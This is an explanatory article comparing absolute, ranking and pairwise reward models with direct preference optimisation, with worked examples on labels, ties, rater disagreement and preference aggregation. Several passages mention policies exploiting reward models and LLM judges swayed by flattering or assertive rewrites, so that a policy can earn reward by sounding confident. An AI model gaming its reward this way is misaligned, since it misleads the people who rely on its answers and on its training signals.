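# Absolute, ranking and pairwise reward models compared with direct preference optimisation

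## Training a language model from judgements of its answers

Reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to train a language model on judgements of answers. A reward model is a second model that predicts those judgements as numerical scores, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score highly. DPO uses no reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better. Developers use these methods to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers helpfully and politely. The judgements may come from paid labellers or from an LLM judge, which is another language model prompted to rate or compare answers.

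### Policies, prompts, answers and rewards

A language model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The text that the user supplies is the prompt, $x$, and the text that comes back is the answer, $y$. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

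$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might give. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is an answer, and the policy is the language model being trained. The reward, $r(x,y)$, is a number that measures how good the answer $y$ is for the prompt $x$. Training changes the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable.

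*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A good answer drafts an apology with a reason and a new date, while a bad one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

The worked examples throughout use a simplified version of this case. Suppose the model can give only three answers to the student's prompt. Answer A is the full apology, B apologises but offers no date, and C is the brush-off. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Before any training on judgements, the model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst answer is the most likely, and the average reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7. In practice, a model has a vast number of possible answers, any long answer has a tiny probability, and nobody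 knows the true rewards.

For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing the last line of a calculation with the correct result. Such checkers cannot tell whether an email is polite or rude. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that they need problems with an accessible correct answer, and that many of them give only one judgement at the end, with no feedback on the steps before it.

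The remaining option is to ask people to judge the answers, but people are slow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Their policy produced two million answers in a training run. They had 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation, the more demanding task, and 5,000 were enough for style. They therefore fitted a model to these human judgements and used its predictions for the answers that no labeller would read.

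### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence of steps that most later work builds on. OpenAI used these steps to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the developers train a general-purpose language model to reproduce them. The result is the starting point for the policy. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference policy, against which the developers measure how far the policy has moved.
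2. Collecting judgements. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to each prompt and labellers judge them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. In any pair taken from such a ranking, the preferred answer is the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one.
3. Fitting a reward model. The developers take a copy of a language model, fit it with an output layer that produces one number in place of next-token probabilities, and adjust it until the numbers agree with the judgements as well as they can.
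4. Reinforcement learning. The policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well.

The developers can repeat the process from the second step, collecting judgements on the improved policy's answers, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The training improved answers enough that labellers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

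Training recipes have since gained more stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that runs supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards on some 10,000 prompts. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ends with a round of reinforcement learning that uses program-checked rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for other tasks, which programs cannot check.

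### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

In the fourth step the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average reward of the answers that the policy gives. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

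$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can move to increase reward.

The three-answer example shows how much depends on $\beta$. The table compares the reference policy, a policy with some probability shifted from C to A, and a policy that always answers A.

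| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (reference) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

Always giving the best answer scores highest at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it scores worse than not training the model.

The penalty is useful because $r$ is only a learned estimate of the true reward, and because reward is not all that matters. The reward model has mostly seen answers from something close to the reference policy, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues, who brought the penalty into this pipeline from earlier work on dialogue and music, used it partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. In their style tasks,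 the labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, also treat the penalty as crucial, because optimising the reward model without it makes the text less coherent.

Developers either fix $\beta$ in advance or adjust it during training to hold the divergence at a target. A common implementation applies the penalty by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each answer's reward. Under the middle policy in the table, with $\beta = 1$, this lowers answer A's reward by $\log(0.5/0.2)$, about 0.92, and raises answer C's by the same amount, because C is less likely than it was under the reference policy. DPO also uses this logarithm, but in a different role.

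Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models on program-checked rewards now leave the penalty out. This is roughly what we would expect if the penalty mainly protects a learned reward, because a checker that compares a final answer with the right one does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning algorithms work from sampled answers because there are too many possible answers to compute the objective exactly. Experiments on reward models and DPO repeatedly use three of these algorithms. REINFORCE samples an answer, compares its reward with a baseline such as the average of past rewards, and makes the answer more or less probable in proportion to the difference. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token. It uses this prediction as a baseline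 for each token and clips its updates to limit how far each one moves the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Much of the difference between them is in the computing resources they need. PPO can need four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. The critic is usually as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the company whose researchers introduced GRPO. PPO's clipping may also do little in this setting. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, which suggests that a policy that starts from a well-trained language model changes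 only slightly with each update.

### Three kinds of reward model, and DPO beside them

Reward models differ in their inputs and in what their outputs mean. An absolute reward model takes a prompt and one answer, and predicts a rating for the answer on a fixed scale, such as 4 out of 5. It is trained on ratings of single answers.

Like an absolute reward model, a ranking reward model reads one answer at a time and returns one number, but it is trained only on comparisons or rankings. Nearly all such models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, as Lambert notes. For answers A, B and C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same preferences as 12, 11 and 10.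 An absolute reward model's scores can't be shifted this way, because a 4 has to mean what the labellers meant by a 4.

A pairwise preference model reads two answers together, first A and then B, and returns the probability that A is preferred. It does not score either answer separately. It might return 0.73, for example, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives when A's score is 1 higher than B's.

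DPO trains a policy directly on the same labelled pairs that a ranking reward model uses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced the third and fourth steps of the pipeline with a single round of training. Its classification loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. In its basic form, DPO is offline training, on a fixed set of answers, whereas the reinforcement learning step is online training, on answers newly sampled from the current policy.

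A reward can still be computed from a policy trained with DPO. For any answer, the policy's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, while an explicit reward comes from a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning subtracts the same expression from the explicit reward as the per-answer KL penalty.

| Method | What it reads | What comes out | Usual training data |
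|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reward model | One answer | A rating on a fixed scale | Ratings of single answers |
| Ranking reward model | One answer | A score that has meaning only relative to other scores | Comparisons or rankings |
| Pairwise preference model | Two answers together | The probability that the first is preferred | Comparisons |
| DPO | A chosen and a rejected answer, each scored separately | A trained policy, with an implicit reward | Comparisons |

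### Two meanings of "pairwise"

In the literature on these methods, "pairwise" can describe either data in which a labeller picked one of two answers, or a model that takes two answers together and gives one verdict. A Bradley–Terry reward model is pairwise only in its data. During training it scores the chosen and rejected answers in separate passes, and only the loss combines the two scores. After training it can score a single answer. DPO is also pairwise only in its data, since it computes the probability of each answer separately, while a pairwise preference model is pairwise in both senses.

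In their survey, Liu and colleagues sort reward models by output into "pointwise" (an independent score for each answer) and "pairwise" (a preference between two). Under this scheme, absolute and ranking reward models are both pointwise, whatever data they learned from. Liu and colleagues therefore correctly describe Skywork-Reward, a family of open reward models, as pointwise in its scoring and trained by "pairwise ranking".

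*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots that play characters, provides the clearest side-by-side case. Its developers started two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained both on the same preference data. One scores each answer alone. The other encodes both answers jointly and predicts which is better, with the better answer placed at random in the first or second position so that its position doesn't reveal the correct choice. The developers introduce both as Bradley–Terry models, so that label doesn't distinguish them. They used only the single-answer scorer to guide reinforcement learning, but used both models to compute win rates during evaluation, partly to guard against a policy that had learned to exploit one of them.

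The single-answer scorer is the natural choice for training, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer rather than a verdict on two. *IRPM* (2026) makes this point about generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. If they judge answers in pairs, their preferences must first be converted into calibrated scores. Generative models that score answers singly avoid the conversion, but they have usually needed ratings of single answers to learn from, and those cost more to collect than comparisons. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for such ratings by training a generative single-answer scorer on comparisons alone, as Bradley–Terry reward models have always done. An LLM judge can act as an absolute reward model if it is prompted with one answer and a scale, or as a pairwise preference model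 if it is asked which of two answers is better, even without any training on labelled pairs.

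## What a rating, a ranking and a pairwise choice each record

The student's email shows how the formats differ. A labeller who rates the three answers from 1 to 5 might give 5 to A (the full apology), 4 to B (the apology without a date) and 1 to C (the brush-off). If the same labeller sees the answers two at a time, they choose A over B, A over C and B over C. If they rank all three, the order is A, B, C. The choices and the ranking can be worked out from the ratings, but not the reverse, because a labeller who thinks all three answers are mediocre and would rate them 3, 2 and 1 makes the same choices.

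| Format | What the labeller does | What the label records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives one answer a number on a fixed scale | How good the answer is, and so how far apart two answers are | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | Which answer is better | How much better it is, and whether either is any good |
| Graded choice | Picks the better answer and says by how much | Which is better, and roughly how strongly | Whether either is any good |
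| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Which is better in every pair | The same as a pairwise choice |

The extra information in ratings is useful only if the numbers mean the same thing throughout the dataset. Some labellers are strict and others lenient, and a labeller's own standards can shift during a session. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, since a labeller who rates everything a point too low would still choose the same answer from a pair. But a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label, and when both answers are rude, one is still labelled as chosen.

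A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices, so ranking four answers yields six. This is efficient because the labeller reads four answers rather than six pairs. However, the six choices are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third choice adds no information. Four answers have only 24 possible orders, whereas six independent choices would have 64 possible outcomes. A labeller who misreads one of the four answers can also get all three pairs that contain it wrong. *Modeling Preferences* (2023), a statistical study of ratings and rankings used together, describes rankings as coarse and mentally demanding, though they force judges to separate items that they might have rated equally. It also lists as a practical difficulty that one reviewer's ratings and ranking can contradict each other.

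### Ties, graded choices and pairs made from ratings

A forced choice records a preference even when two answers are about equally good. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert contrasts two scales. One has five points and runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, has eight points and no midpoint, so the rater must always favour one answer. Whatever the scale, most developers then reduce the labels to chosen and rejected answers for the Bradley–Terry loss.

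This reduction wastes information that developers have paid for. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give Llama 3 as an example. Its labellers marked each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The developers merged the first two grades and discarded the pairs with the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues would instead turn each grade into a number $z$ between 0 and 1: 1 if A is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, and so on down to 0. The loss for a pair with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ is then

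$$-z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An ordinary choice has $z=1$ or $z=0$, which leaves one term. A tie pulls the two scores together. In their experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, and including some tied pairs helped even when the total number of pairs stayed the same. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also keep the ties, but do so by extending the Bradley–Terry model itself.

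The meaning of 0.75 is less clear. The method assumes that the average label equals the share of people who would prefer A, so Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. A labeller who takes the words in their ordinary sense will instead report how strongly they themselves prefer it.

Some developers convert ratings into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs highly rated answers with low-rated ones. A pair rated 5 and 4 is then recorded the same way as one rated 2 and 1 or 5 and 1, and two equal ratings give no preference. Any errors in the ratings carry over to the pairs.

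### Cost and reliability when people judge

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether ratings converted into choices are at least as accurate as direct choices, since ratings contain more information. The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned the 100 participants in each to one of two versions. In one version, participants entered a number for each item. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the entered numbers into choices and compared the errors in the two versions.

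| Task | Error, direct choices | Error, converted ratings | Median time, choices | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
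| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct ratings, so "error" in those rows means how often participants disagreed with each other.

Direct choices did better than choices inferred from ratings in all seven tasks and took 27 to 73 per cent as long, though some of the saving may come from entering one answer per pair instead of two. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then comparing the scores. Converting ratings to choices is harmless only if both have the same kind of random error, and the experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) contradict that assumption. The advantage of direct choices was largest for physical quantities such as distance. It was only 2 and 5 percentage points for judging taglines and search results, which is closer to judging a chatbot's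 answers.

A lower error rate isn't enough reason to collect choices instead of ratings, because each choice carries only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the best accuracy that each format allows. With $n$ ratings spread evenly over $d$ items, the squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the noise in a rating. The error from choices also shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, so a larger dataset doesn't favour either format. Which one is more accurate depends on how much noisier the ratings are, but their bounds for choices are too loose to give the exact noise level at which choices become more accurate. They advise running a small pilot on items with known answers and measuring the noise in both formats. A pilot would cost little compared with a typical contract for human data, which Lambert puts at about $500,000, with much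 of the first batches thrown away.

### Cost and reliability when a language model judges

For LLM judges, however, the evidence suggests that separate scores are more reliable than pairwise choices. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families score answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. They then had each judge's less preferred answer rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of pairwise judgements, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the preference was derived from two separate scores.

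The judges also rarely declared ties in direct comparisons. For 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check, the researchers produced pairs of answers that followed every instruction. When scoring the answers separately, judges gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but when comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

These results alone don't show that scoring is better, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would also be hard to distract. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all three of a prompt's instructions with answers that broke one, two or three. Scores and pairwise choices both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while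 accuracy from scores barely changed. Scoring can therefore detect clear faults, but the test doesn't show whether it can distinguish between two good answers.

Llama 3 judges were also inconsistent when comparing three answers. In 8 to 11 per cent of cases, they preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. When they ranked three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether asking for an explanation before the verdict would help, so the figures may be too pessimistic for current judges. But if a judge favours confident-sounding answers, a policy trained on its pairwise verdicts can earn reward by sounding confident.

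### Ten raters who disagree

The format also affects whose view prevails when people want different things. Suppose ten raters judge two wedding toasts on a scale from 0 to 4. Toast A includes a joke about the groom's first marriage, and toast B is conventional. Six raters enjoy the joke, and four find it cruel.

| | Toast A | Toast B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of the six | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from each of the four | 0 | 4 |
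| Mean rating | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Share who prefer it | 60% | 40% |

A model that learns to predict the mean rating will put B one point ahead. If each rater chooses the toast they rated higher, 60 per cent choose A, and the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Collecting more choices of this kind wouldn't show which toast has the higher mean rating. If the six had given A 4 and B 0, and the four had given A 3 and B 4, the choices would be the same, but A would have the higher mean, by 3.6 to 1.6.

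Graded choices recover some of the strength of preference that a plain pairwise choice loses. If the six say that A is slightly better ($z=0.75$) and the four say that it is worse ($z=0$), the average label is 0.45 and B gets the higher fitted score. But if the raters follow the guideline of Liu, Pan and colleagues and correctly estimate the share of people who would prefer A, the average is 0.6 and A gets the higher score.

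One objection to the mean is that ratings are not comparable between people. The four raters may always use the ends of the scale, so that their 0 means no more than another person's 2. If we stretch each rater's two ratings to fill the same range, only their order is left, and A wins by six votes to four.

Differences in strictness don't affect the comparison here, because every rater judged both toasts, and someone who marks both down by a point leaves the gap between them unchanged. The result does depend on how much each person's points are worth. The four raters who prefer B do so by a total of 16 points, while the six who prefer A do so by a total of 6, so B stays ahead as long as a point from the four is worth more than three eighths of a point from the six.

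Using choices also involves comparing people, because counting each choice as one vote treats all preferences as equally strong. In this case, that seems less plausible than taking the ratings at face value. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a more formal reason to average people's rewards. Many different sets of personal rewards can fit the same preferences, since adding a constant to one person's rewards changes none of their choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards orders the answers the same way for every set that fits. Equal weights are the natural default, because any others would count some people for more. However, they measure the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant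 one. Someone who doubts that feelings can be compared between people need not accept this measure.

Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate if they know that the mean decides the outcome. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) warn in *Distributional Preference Learning* that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What pairwise labels cannot show about the raters

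Preference datasets often pool labels without recording who gave them, which can hide even the existence of two groups of raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose half of the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. Each answer then wins 50 per cent of its comparisons, as it would if the raters had no preference at all. If each rater makes only one choice, no number of raters is enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

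Asking raters to choose among three answers can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have the values −1, 0 and 1, and the reward is 2 times that value for half the raters and −2 times that value for the other half. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Raters who like length pick the long answer 87 per cent of the time, the medium one 12 per cent and the short one 2 per cent, and the other half do the reverse. Together they pick the short, medium and long answers 44, 12 and 44 per cent of the time, whereas indifferent raters would pick each a third of the time. In pairwise comparisons, the medium answer wins half the time against either rival, just as it would with indifferent raters.

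Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per rater can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires unlimited raters, sufficiently varied answers and rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. There is no agreed list of features for text, so real data may reveal much less. Developers also lose the benefit if they split each ranking into separate pairs for training, because the pairs only provide win rates.

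An even split can also come from guessing. A rater who thinks two answers are equal, or can't compare them, still has to pick one if the interface has no other option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference, not whether raters firmly disagree, waver or guess. Developers would want to respond differently in each case, for example by personalising answers if the disagreement is firm and averaging it away if it is noise.

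Two changes to data collection would separate these cases. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. In a large population with fixed preferences split 60 to 40, like the ten raters, two random people disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but nobody disagrees with their own earlier choice. If everyone instead wavered and picked A 60 per cent of the time, both rates would be 48 per cent. Repeat labels also help in training. Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction to DPO that needs only a second label from the same person for each pair.

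### How training on comparisons combines people's preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what a reward model learns from people with different preferences. They assume unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any score to any answer. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. A model fitted to ratings by least squares instead converges to each answer's mean utility, which is how much people value it on average.

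One example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. A minority badly need the information. A chatbot trained on comparisons learns to leave it out, whereas one trained on ratings would include it.

The two methods order answers the same way if the variation between raters is independent from answer to answer and has the same well-behaved distribution for each, so ordinary noise does little harm. But the methods can differ even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher mean utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method of learning from comparisons fails to order answers by their mean utility for at least one population.

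The problem can arise from mixed instructions as well as mixed values. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on all of them isn't given the criterion used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 52 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both.

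Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward also ranks answers by Borda count. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. In one of their examples, two equally large groups assign rewards of 6 and 3 to the first answer, 1 and 9 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third. The second answer has the highest mean. DPO also ranks it highest when the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers, but ranks the first answer highest when that share rises to 4 per cent, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

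In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility alignment methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u_A-u_B))$. A higher $\lambda$ means that people more reliably choose the option with higher utility for them.

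Some unreliability in people's choices is useful. Someone who barely prefers A will often pick B, so how often people pick A depends partly on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one rating point equals one unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The wedding raters then pick their preferred toast with probability 0.73 when the gap is one point and 0.98 when it is four. A wins only 45 per cent of the choices, so the comparisons favour B, as the mean ratings do. If one point equals two units, the probabilities rise to 0.88 and nearly 1, and A wins 53 per cent, so the comparisons no longer agree with the mean ratings.

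With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

The minimum distortion is about 1.08 for $\lambda=1$ and 2.5 for $\lambda=5$. Nash learning, which uses a pairwise preference model, achieves this minimum. Reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward model and DPO are equivalent in this analysis. For large $\lambda$, their distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with $\lambda$ when the policy must stay close to the reference policy.

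These are worst cases, and distortion can be much lower in real populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that fared worst, and a method that adapts the policy to groups known in advance reduced this to 1.08.

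Alignment can have goals other than maximising average utility. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if slightly more than half of people prefer A to B, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives A. They propose population-proportional alignment, which requires the probability of each answer to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise data do not fully determine those shares. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first.

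Pairwise data do limit the share of people who can favour each answer. Anyone who ranks an answer first will choose it over every rival, so an answer that wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with some rival can be the favourite of at most 30 per cent of people. Kim and colleagues estimate which shares are possible and build the policy from them. With only two answers, the comparisons give the exact shares, so a perfectly proportional policy would give the wedding toast with the joke six times in ten. Like a majority vote, the policy would not reflect how much the other four raters dislike that toast.

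## Absolute reward models, which predict a rating

An absolute reward model learns from ratings, so it can distinguish a good answer that narrowly loses a comparison from a very bad one. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) points out that training on pairs can penalise both equally.

### Fitting a model to ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a typical design. A language model reads the prompt and the answer. A linear layer then multiplies the model's internal representation of the last token, $h(x,y)$, by a list of learned weights, $w$, to give a predicted rating. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the actual rating, $s$:

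$$\big(w^\top h(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

A real representation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show one step of training. Suppose the representation is (1, 2) and the weights are (0.5, 1), so the predicted rating is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. The labeller rated the answer 4, so the loss, which depends on this answer alone, is (2.5 − 4)² = 2.25. The gradient with respect to the weights is 2 × (2.5 − 4) × (1, 2) = (−3, −6). With a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.65, 1.3), the prediction rises to 3.25 and the loss falls to 0.56.

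### Several attributes, one reward

HelpSteer2's labellers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the linear layer has five outputs, one for each rating. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality. A model trained only on which answers people chose can confuse the two, because longer answers tend to be more helpful.

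Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. An answer with scores of 3, 2 and 4 on these attributes gets 5.35, and one with 2, 3 and 4 gets 5.5. Swapping the first two weights would reverse the order, and the ratings don't show which weights are right. The researchers chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, so comparisons determined how to combine the absolute scores. The relative weights of helpfulness and correctness probably mattered little, since their ratings had a correlation of 0.94. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up that compares ratings with pairwise labels, also trains a model on helpfulness alone, which avoids the need to choose weights.

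Fixed weights give each attribute the same importance for every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but not when it asks for help with mathematics. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts scores for 19 attributes, and a small second network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying language model. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ratings, because the second network was trained on ten sets of labelled pairs.

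A weighted average can also hide differences, because strength on one attribute can cancel weakness on another. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards an answer for being close to the best results in its group on every criterion and far from the worst. In the paper's experiments, policies trained this way averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for policies trained on a weighted average of the same kind of judgements.

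### Scores from judges, rubrics and programs

A learned rating is only one source of an absolute signal.

| Source | What sets the scale | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rating | Ratings of other answers | Any number |
| LLM judge | The judge's instructions and its own tendencies | Usually a few grades, such as 1 to 10 |
| Rubric | A list of criteria and their weights | The share of the weighted criteria that the answer meets |
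| Program | A test or a correct result | Pass or fail |

LLM judges differ in how they use the same scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares judges that scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while two Qwen3 models gave scores concentrated near 10. An 8 can therefore be a high score from one judge and a low one from another. Developers can make scores more consistent by describing the grades in the instructions. The instructions in *IRPM*, for example, reserve 8 to 10 for excellent answers and put any harmful answer between 0 and 1.

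A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria, often written for a particular prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula for a judge that marks each criterion true or false:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

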